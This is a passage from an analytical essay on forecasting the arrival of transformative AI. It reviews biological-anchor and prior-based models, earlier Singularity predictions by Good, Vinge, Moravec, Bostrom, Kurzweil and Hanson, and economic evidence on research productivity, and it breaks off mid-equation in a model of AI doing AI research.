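In 2020 Cotra tried to forecast when AI would bring about transformative change by replacing the unknown difficulty with something people can measure, the computation needed to train such a system. Scott Alexander explained the method in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that performs as much. She lowered that requirement over time to allow for better algorithms, and forecast when someone would be able to afford it.

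Nobody knew how to calculate a training requirement from the brain, so Cotra used several biological quantities as anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second, the estimate Davidson used, thirty years of this comes to about 10^24 operations, roughly three times the 3 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3. Another was the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which Davidson, citing Cotra's draft, put at 10^41. Other anchors were estimates of the computation needed to train a network comparable to a brain on tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Cotra weighted the anchors, combined them, and got a median date of about 2053.

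In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median forward to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. Her probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 a year in the following decade. That pattern makes sense if spending on computation grows quickly and then levels off.

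By 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traced the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, relying on a comparison John Crox had made using Epoch's measurements. Cotra had expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computation. However, she expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. The difference in algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective computation growth on a logarithmic scale.

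Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the computation researchers needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad goal. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. The 2012 test had become easy, so she should have raised the rate.

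If the goal is twelve powers of ten away, reaching it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Errors in the anchors matter less. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 operations, ten thousand times Davidson's figure, but at 3.6-fold growth the difference adds only about seven years to the date the anchor implies.

Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, gave a median of 2043. Crox's update moved the date to about 2030, partly because of faster growth and partly because Crox judged that AI systems could already automate a small share of AI research, which left less progress to be made. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

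### Whether the anchors meant anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected at the time that the anchors had no known connection with what it takes to build AI. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050. Alexander replies that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that the odd anchors hardly affected the answer. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and using only the human brain anchor, with tasks of hours to days, gives nearly the same date.

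*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* rejects that defence because averaging several estimates reduces random error but can't help if the method of producing them is unsound. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Even if an estimate like that cancels out another extreme, that is no reason to trust what remains.

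That criticism is right about the average, but it doesn't show that the central anchor was badly chosen. The rejoinder also argues that Yudkowsky's new approach did arrive, with models that do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander considers this a bend in the trend around 2024, too small to undermine a model that covers so many powers of ten. Cotra's model measured the computation used in training and did not account separately for computation used in answering.

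Both essays judge the original forecast partly by what informed people now expect. Alexander is impressed that the corrected model gives 2030, which matches current opinion, and his critic says that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right. But AGI has not arrived on the definitions these forecasters use, so the date is still untested. The forecast of growth in effective computation can already be checked, and it was much too low.

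### One problem or many

AGI may need several separate breakthroughs. Davidson tried a version of his model in which researchers must solve several independent problems, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 rose from 4.2% with one problem to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed at about 25%. With more problems, solving them all in the first few decades becomes very unlikely, so more of that 25% falls in later decades. Davidson also made no assumption about how many problems were still unsolved in 2020, so there might have been only one.

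If the difficulty of each part stays fixed instead, adding parts delays the date. With Cotton-Barratt's thousandfold range and effort growing at 10% a year, the wait for an even chance of success is 36 years. It rises to 68 years if success requires ten independent parts, each as hard as the original problem and each receiving as much effort. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether "AGI has many parts" should raise their estimate of its total difficulty or whether that estimate already accounts for the parts.

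Solving parts of a problem gives only weak evidence about how much work remains. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case progress on the others hardly helps. But when each solution is useful by itself, people see steady progress instead of a long wait. If a field doubled its effort on each of a hundred independent problems, with difficulties spread over the same thousandfold range, it would solve about ten of them. The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure this kind of progress by asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come.

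### What failure so far shows

In Davidson's model, how much 70 years without AGI should lower a forecaster's estimate depends on what they expected at the start. Someone who gave the first year a 1 in 100 chance of producing AGI should now give the next year 1 in 170. Someone who began at 1 in 1,000 should have moved only to 1 in 1,070, because 70 years of failure are hardly surprising on that view. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

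The start date also matters for people who were optimistic at first. With p at 1/100, counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 9% to 12%. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, cuts the chance to 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 140 to 220 trials, and the chance was 4 to 5%.

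One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" because research is continuous and nobody can point to the first attempt at AGI. Davidson answers that the trials are only a way to produce a spread of possible dates. If the forecaster chooses p to give a reasonable chance of success over the first 50 or 100 years, it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. This answers the objection, but the forecaster still has to decide what a reasonable chance was in 1956.

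Under Cotton-Barratt's even spread, failure raises the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed. If total effort has grown tenfold without success, the lower third of the thousandfold range is ruled out, and that chance rises from 10% to 15%. After a hundredfold increase, it is 30%. In Davidson's version based on research effort, by contrast, each failure makes the next 1% increase in effort less likely to succeed. The results differ because Cotton-Barratt's range has an upper limit. Each failure leaves less of that range where success could still come, whereas without a limit, failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked.

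Cotton-Barratt also considered the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and in which each further doubling of effort has the same chance of solving the problem. A LessWrong reader of his essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether the difficulty of any known set of solved problems follows that pattern. Without such data, forecasters have to judge which way failure should move a forecast.

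A forecaster learns more from a failed prediction when the method names a specific threshold. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twenty times the 10^24 that Davidson's figures imply for a human brain over thirty years, and it was not AGI. AI systems can now do most tasks that take people a few seconds, so Alexander considers the anchor based on tasks of that length ruled out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has replaced the biological anchors with METR's time horizons in its own model. It uses them to estimate how much effective computation is needed for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate is then based on measurements of AI systems instead of brains, but the forecaster still has to guess how long a time horizon such an AI would need.

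## Transhumanist and futurist arguments for early dates

Long before Cotra compared computers with brains, a handful of mathematicians, roboticists and philosophers made the same comparison and concluded that machines would overtake people within a few decades. Some were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. Most called the outcome the Singularity, the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. Their dates were early because each treated some difficulty as small, whether that was the software, the understanding of the brain, the step from human-level to far greater intelligence, or the time that physical and social change takes.

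### Good's explosion and Vinge's window

The British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

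The intelligence explosion starts only once the machine exists, so it can't explain why Good expected the machine within 35 years. He said its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons store meanings and memories. His date assumes that researchers would soon gain the rest of that understanding. Good also didn't specify how quickly each machine would improve on the last. A machine that takes ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself satisfies his premises, but that is too slow to be an explosion. Formal models of self-improvement are attempts to specify this rate.

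The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the last thirty years. He saw four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mostly on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous few decades.

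He expected software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. That leaves little time in his window. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. If hardware took the full forty years, the window would close before work on the software had properly begun.

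A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about 50 years if power doubles every 18 months. Vinge thought the Singularity might then never happen. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate its design, and progress would end in a golden age.

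Vinge expected combining people with computers to be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. In 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test, so by a loose enough standard superhuman intelligence had already arrived. Vinge wanted a stronger kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not produce a single human insight, so a human mind running a million times faster might also fall short. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the stronger kind would be like, which makes it hard to tell when it has been reached.

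Social resistance hardly affects Vinge's date. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. That is a reason to expect that no ban would last for ever, but a twenty-year delay would be enough to spoil a forecast with a twenty-five-year window.

### Dates from the brain's computing power

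*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain. Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. A program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

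Moravec checked his calculation of the brain's processing speed against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at about a thirtieth of that speed. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use only a thirtieth of his brain's processing speed for chess, so the two should have been about equal. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check is weak.

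Moravec's estimate for the brain also depends on his choice to scale up from the retina by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons would lower the estimate to 10^12 instructions a second, which the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could already perform.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper one. He multiplied the number of neurons (10^11) by the synapses on each (5,000), the signals each synapse carries per second (100) and the bits in each signal (5), and rounded the result to 10^17. In 2005 he added a third figure, based on a project that was simulating neurons in much more chemical and electrical detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would need about 2 × 10^19. The table starts from the fastest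 supercomputer at the end of 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second.

| Computing power needed, in operations per second | Doublings needed | Years at 12 months per doubling | Years at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (retina scaled by neurons) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^14 (retina scaled by volume) | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 10^17 (signals at every synapse) | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 × 10^19 (detailed simulation) | 24 | 24 | 36 |

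A disagreement of seven orders of magnitude moves the date by 24 to 36 years. Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower of his original bounds and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. He added up to ten years before AI researchers would have such machines to work with. He thought Moore's law had much predictive power for only about fifteen years, and the last of those dates lay beyond that period.

Moravec expected a longer wait because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

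These dates are for hardware. To turn them into dates for intelligence, Moravec relied on the pattern that AI programs had improved as fast as researchers got faster computers. Programs could read printed text well once ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions a second, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 million. In the decades when AI seemed stuck, researchers had been using increasingly cheap machines, so their computing power had stayed at about the level of an insect's brain. If the pattern holds all the way to human level, AI will reach that level almost as soon as the hardware is available.

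Bostrom made a separate estimate for the software, which he called "a wild guess", that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He had some evidence that there was not much to learn. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is a general learning device that experience shapes, designers copying it need only a suitable starting structure and a few learning rules, which Bostrom thought might number as few as two or three.

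That makes the software problem smaller, but it doesn't show that anyone will solve it in fifteen years. Bostrom dismissed backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, because it became too slow as networks grew. He also argued that AI's early failures were no evidence against later success, since the computers of the time were too weak. Davidson later used the same reasoning to justify a recent start date for his count of failed trials. This reasoning is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's capacity. If 10^12 operations a second were enough, inadequate hardware could no longer explain AI's failures by 1997.

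In 2008 Bostrom added a note to the paper explaining that he had presented the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was also a case against it. Overall, he gave superintelligence by that date less than a 50% chance, so readers who took 2033 as his median forecast were mistaken.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made the much broader claim that technology continues biological evolution and that progress speeds up because each stage provides better tools for creating the next. He acknowledged that any particular technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but said that people then switch to a new approach and growth continues. Integrated circuits were the fifth approach to computing since the 1890s, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.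 He expected them to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He also wrote down a simple model for computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computation. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the computation they do:

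dW/dt = c · N · V

W and V grow exponentially if spending stays constant, and their growth rate rises if spending grows exponentially. The model leaves out human researchers and any increase in the difficulty of discovery. It assumes that a given amount of computation always produces the same amount of knowledge, however much people have already discovered.

The evidence for a general law is weaker outside computing. Kurzweil said the law applies to all technology, but some of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data had not improved significantly. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere, but credited him with knowing that every one of them must eventually bend.

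Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that people in the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. That is a growth rate g of 6.9% a year, which gives about 14,800 years of progress over a century in the simple model of the date. Getting 20,000 requires counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

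He seems to have used the same shortcut when he said that a century of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, would take only 25 years. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the first two decades contain 60 years of progress and half of the third adds another 40. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the same progress takes 30 years. Both errors make progress look faster than his own assumption implies, although neither makes much difference.

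The choice of what to measure matters far more. Kurzweil thought the rate of "paradigm shifts", fundamental changes in how people do something, was doubling every decade. He supported this with a list of events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, whose intervals shrink from billions of years to a few years. But someone has to choose the events, and people notice many more distinct changes in the recent past than in the remote past, which alone would make the intervals shrink. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet objected that other measures behind such claims are no better. The number of patents filed each year, for example, reflects how many people work in a field. He argued that scientific progress has been roughly linear even as the number of scientists grew exponentially.

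Suppose a paradigm shift took five years in 2000. If that time halves every decade, a shift takes less than two days by 2100, and about 3,000 shifts happen over the century. It is hard to imagine a fundamental change in how people build things or treat diseases being completed in two days unless people play almost no part in it.

Computing offers a better test because Kurzweil had data on 49 machines. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. He fitted a formula in which the rate of doubling itself grows 3.4-fold per century, or doubles about every 57 years. If each doubling of computing power counts as one unit of progress, the formula gives 196 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, far below his figure of 20,000. If progress means the raw number of calculations, the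 formula gives vastly more than 20,000.

| Time for the rate of progress to double | Progress in 100 years, in years at the starting rate | Time needed for the first 100 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14,800 | 30 years |
| 20 years | 890 | 43 years |
| 30 years | 390 | 52 years |
| 57 years | 196 | 65 years |
| never doubles | 100 | 100 years |

If the rate of progress takes 20 years to double instead of ten, the century's total progress falls by a factor of more than sixteen, but a task that would take 100 years at the present pace is delayed by only 13 years. Forecasts of nearer events are therefore less sensitive to the doubling time than the century's total is. Kurzweil made one such forecast about nanotechnology, in reply to a Nobel laureate who had said that people would not see self-replicating machines of molecular size for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred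 years was a reasonable estimate at today's rate of progress, so the machines were 25 calendar years away. That conversion works only if the laureate had assumed a constant rate, because otherwise Kurzweil counted acceleration twice.

### From cheap hardware to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil put the capacity of the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains around 2049. Under his formula, these dates depend little on his estimate of the brain's capacity, and a tenfold error moves the first date by only about three years.

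*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Ray Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He predicted that the Singularity would follow by 2045, when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. His dates have hardly changed since. According to Penguin's description of a more recent book of his, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI by 2045, although the predicted gain in intelligence is now a millionfold.

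If $1,000 buys the hardware around 2023, the date of 2029 leaves about six years for the software to catch up. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. His main plan for the software was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design. He compared this with the human genome project, which critics had expected to take thousands of years and which finished slightly early. But the genome project was complete once it had sequenced the DNA, while researchers with a map of the brain's connections would still have to work out what those connections do. Kurzweil also thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send billions of microscopic robots through the brain's blood vessels, and he expected such robots to be viable by 2030, a year after his own date.

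Beyond human level, he expected most progress to come from faster thinking. If scientists became a million times more intelligent and thought a million times faster, he wrote, an hour would bring a century of progress. An hour at that speed is equivalent to 114 years of thinking, so his estimate counts only thinking time. Their experiments, factories and clinical trials would also have to run a million times faster. Even some transhumanists rejected his view, including Max More, who thought that institutions would slow change.

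Kurzweil also expects a slower transition than Vinge. He leaves sixteen years between his two dates, 2029 and 2045, while Vinge thought the human era might end within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or within a day or two. A forecaster can accept Kurzweil's 2029 date and still disagree with both of them about what follows.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson also thinks a sudden speed-up is possible, but his argument comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he described world output over the last two million years as a series of periods, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. In round numbers, output doubled every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization.

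Growth became nearly 280 times as fast at the first change and 60 times as fast at the second. If a third change sped up growth by a factor within that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson estimated the timing from the amount of growth in each period. Output had grown by a factor of a few hundred before a new mode replaced the old one. That much growth takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the industrial pace. He concluded that a new mode might appear within the next century, but said the evidence for this was weak.

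Hanson's method is weak because there have been only two such changes and nobody measured economic output in the Stone Age. It also can't identify the technology responsible. However, it avoids some of the assumptions that make the other dates so early. It doesn't require an estimate of the brain's capacity or a theory of how to write the software. Because he uses total output, the doubling times already include the time that farmers and factory owners took to adopt new methods.

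On Kurzweil's assumption, the rate of progress should have risen about sixfold between 2000 and 2026. World economic growth has not risen like this, although he could answer that output is the wrong measure. On Hanson's account, growth should stay steady right up to the change. The lack of acceleration so far therefore doesn't count against his forecast, but it also means that ordinary economic statistics can give little evidence that the change is coming.

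### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's dates in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time. They argued that scientists would have to speed up enormously in understanding every aspect of the human brain to keep to Kurzweil's schedule, and that the history of science gives no reason to expect this.

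AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out an argument that human-level AI is unlikely by 2045. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They are unlikely to understand the brain by 2045 because discoveries in neuroscience come irregularly and do not seem to be accelerating. Duplicating a brain also depends on neuroscience, since it requires knowing how the brain's parts behave. AI research, which could create an equivalent from scratch, showed no sign of exponential improvement either.

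Allen and Greaves attributed the slow pace to what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories get more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the structure of the brain is getting harder to understand as people learn more about it. In the earlier formula, every step forward reveals more distance to cover, lowers the rate of progress, or both.

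Allen and Greaves's argument contains no numbers. AI Impacts points out that even if progress is slow and there is far to go, researchers won't necessarily miss a particular date. To show that they would, Allen and Greaves needed some measure of how far brain science had come and how fast it was moving. Kurzweil had no such measure either. His data covered computing and the resolution of brain scans, and he assumed that understanding of the brain would keep up.

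Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, arguing that Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the complexity of the brain by treating each of its circuits as a separate design that scientists would have to work out individually. The genome, he said, is far too small to describe so many designs. He had set out the calculation in *One Half an Argument*, an earlier essay on Edge. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 23 million bytes. (He later used a figure of about 50 million.) A full description of the connections in an adult brain would take about a million times as much information. The genome must therefore specify a process that builds the same kinds of structure repeatedly, starting with a lot of randomness and letting the brain organise itself as it interacts with the world.

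The genome's size limits the length of the recipe for a brain, which is a good argument against the idea that the brain contains trillions of separate secrets. It has a large gap as an argument for an early date, because people may still need a very long time to find or understand a short recipe. Mathematicians have been unable to prove Goldbach's conjecture for nearly three centuries, even though it fits on one line. The genome also works only inside a cell, whose chemistry turns DNA into proteins and proteins into tissue, so anyone who wants to read the recipe must understand that chemistry too.

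Others thought that both sides had exaggerated the need for understanding. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning allows people to simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered that a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of their article, objected that they had treated replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite. Allen and Greaves had said that a computer could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, and the commenter guessed that strong AI would not be far off once a machine could.

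### What later AI progress bears on

Language models can now make that inference and many others like it. The companies that built them did not have a detailed theory of the brain. They connected huge numbers of very simplified neurons and trained the result on text, and later by trial and error. Of the three routes that Allen and Greaves considered, the third has worked best so far. Their claim that machines with broad skills in language and reasoning would have to wait for a deep understanding of human cognition now looks wrong. Their further claim, that the software for a singularity requires that understanding, is still open.

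Kurzweil can't take much credit for his main plan either, since nobody got the software by copying a scanned brain. His 2001 essay came much closer with another suggestion, that people might train large neural networks and that computers would learn by reading the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read with understanding in the 2010s. His point about the genome also loosely fits what happened. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the trained model, because nearly all of the model's content comes from the data. This supports the general idea that a short set of instructions and a lot of experience can produce complicated abilities, but it isn't evidence about how the brain does it.

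Bostrom was right to look for a few general learning rules, but he mistakenly dismissed backpropagation after judging it by networks of a few thousand neurons. It scaled extremely well with faster computers and more data, and developers use it to train nearly all of today's leading models. His date for software therefore depended on progress in neuroscience that the eventual method hardly needed, and a forecaster who tracked only neuroscience would have missed the progress made with backpropagation.

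Moravec was mostly right about the link between hardware and performance, but wrong about the economics. He thought developers would wait for machines that cost $1,000. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on training GPT-3 alone, because a company can train a model once and then run copies of it for millions of users. Moravec himself expected large computers at a factory to do the training and robots with smaller processors to receive the results, yet he based his date on the price of the small machine. Had he used the price of the large one, he would have predicted an earlier start to serious work.

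None of this is strong evidence for or against the complexity brake as a general claim. The brake may not have applied to the brain science that AI developers bypassed, but it could apply to AI research if each improvement takes more researchers, computation or specialised knowledge than the last. The success of language models also does not show that machines will go quickly from human level to far beyond it, or that laboratories and factories could keep up if they did. However, AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so researchers can begin to measure how much each generation helps to produce the next, a figure missing from Good's argument.

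## Whether research gets harder as it advances

Allen and Greaves did not measure their complexity brake, but economists have measured something close to it, the number of researchers a field needs to keep improving at the same rate. That number has risen a great deal in most of the fields studied. Some of those fields still improved steadily because they kept adding researchers. A forecaster therefore needs to know what happens if the number of researchers grows more slowly, and what happens if AI systems do the research themselves.

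### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat a technology's growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If improving a technology by 10% a year takes 1,000 researchers at first and 2,000 later, research productivity, meaning the improvement per researcher, has halved. In the best-known case, Moore's law, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

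For most fields, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This may exaggerate the growth in research effort. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so the wages of equally talented people may have risen faster than the data suggest. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) repeats the calculations with wages growing an extra 1% a year, and the table gives these more cautious results.

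| Field | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Density | −5.8% |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | Total factor productivity | −4.1% |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | Total factor productivity | −2.7% |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −8.9% or −5.2% |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −2.4% or +2.3% |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Number approved each year | −2.5% |

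Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. For each crop, the first figure counts only research on the plants' biological efficiency, and the second adds research on protecting them from pests and disease. Research became more productive in only one case in the table, cotton with crop protection included. Bad weather and pests also affect yields, but according to an OECD review, broader measures of American farm technology have slowed too, which a changing climate or more pests can't easily explain.

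Progress in medicine is harder to measure. In the main calculation for new drugs, research productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was a factor of five below its 1970 level. But this calculation counts drug approvals, which gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at cancer and heart disease, measuring effort by scientific publications and progress by years of life saved. There too, the same amount of research tended to save fewer years of life over time.

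The chip result depends on which companies are included. Bloom and colleagues collected research spending for more than 35 firms and used patents to estimate how much of it concerned semiconductors. The blog Nintil points out that including Intel sharply lowers the estimates, and raises the possibility that some companies got worse at research. That might explain part of the fall in research productivity for chips, but it would be a strange coincidence if companies had also got worse at breeding corn and developing drugs.

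Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a more direct challenge, from a study that followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. The number of patents per unit of research input rose on average, and firms whose patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in labour productivity. But patents differ enormously in value, and firms may file more of them for legal reasons. Patent counts also differ from the measure used by Bloom and colleagues, who count each 1% improvement as the same amount of progress, however good the technology already is. A firm could get more patents from every researcher and still find each further 1% harder to achieve. Forecasters who extend exponential trends need percentage improvements, so Bloom and colleagues' measure is more useful to them.

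### Why exponential progress can hide rising difficulty

Charles Jones, one of the authors of the 2020 paper, had proposed a simple model of research in 1995. If A is the level of the technology and L the amount of research effort, then with suitable units

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The other constant, β, measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

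g = L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is positive, every improvement in A lowers the growth rate unless L rises to compensate. Suppose L grows at a rate n. The first factor then grows at λn, while the second shrinks at βg. The growth rate stays constant when these cancel, so that λn = βg, or

g = (λ/β) · n

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or how many times performance doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate n as yearly effort, so dividing the growth rate of performance by n gives the returns. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew 35% a year with continuous compounding, so returns were about 5.

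Research productivity fell faster for chips than for agriculture, but the returns to chip research were much higher. In Bloom and colleagues' cautious estimates, β is 0.2 for chips, 1.6 for American agriculture and 2.5 for the whole economy. They set λ to 1, so the corresponding returns (λ/β) are 5, about 0.6 and 0.4. Chip research needed so many more people mainly because chips improved so much. Forecasters can learn little from a fall in research productivity unless they compare it with how far the technology advanced over the same period.

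The model also predicts what happens when growth in research effort slows. The table shows this for chips, starting from a doubling time of two years.

| Growth in research effort from now on | Doubling time after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year, as before | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3.5% a year | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| None | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | 7.4 years |

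If growth in effort halves, the doubling time eventually doubles to four years, but the change takes decades. Extending the old trend therefore produces a small error over a few years and a large one over forty. Progress continues even if the number of researchers never grows again. *Draft for comment*, an online essay on Bloom and colleagues' work, similarly argues that ideas becoming harder to find does not by itself imply stagnation, and that many readers outside economics have misread the finding.

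Productivity grows more slowly where returns to research are low. With returns of 0.4, 4% annual growth in research effort produces 1.6% annual growth in productivity. If growth in effort drops to 1%, productivity growth falls towards 0.4%. A single industry can recruit people from other industries for a long time, but a whole economy can't keep increasing its number of researchers faster than its population forever unless it can add researchers that aren't human, such as AI systems.

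### When the technology does the research

Suppose AI systems take over all AI research, and A is the efficiency of their algorithms. Algorithms that are twice as efficient allow the same computers to do twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A, and writing c for a constant, gives

dA/dt = c · A^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+λ−β)

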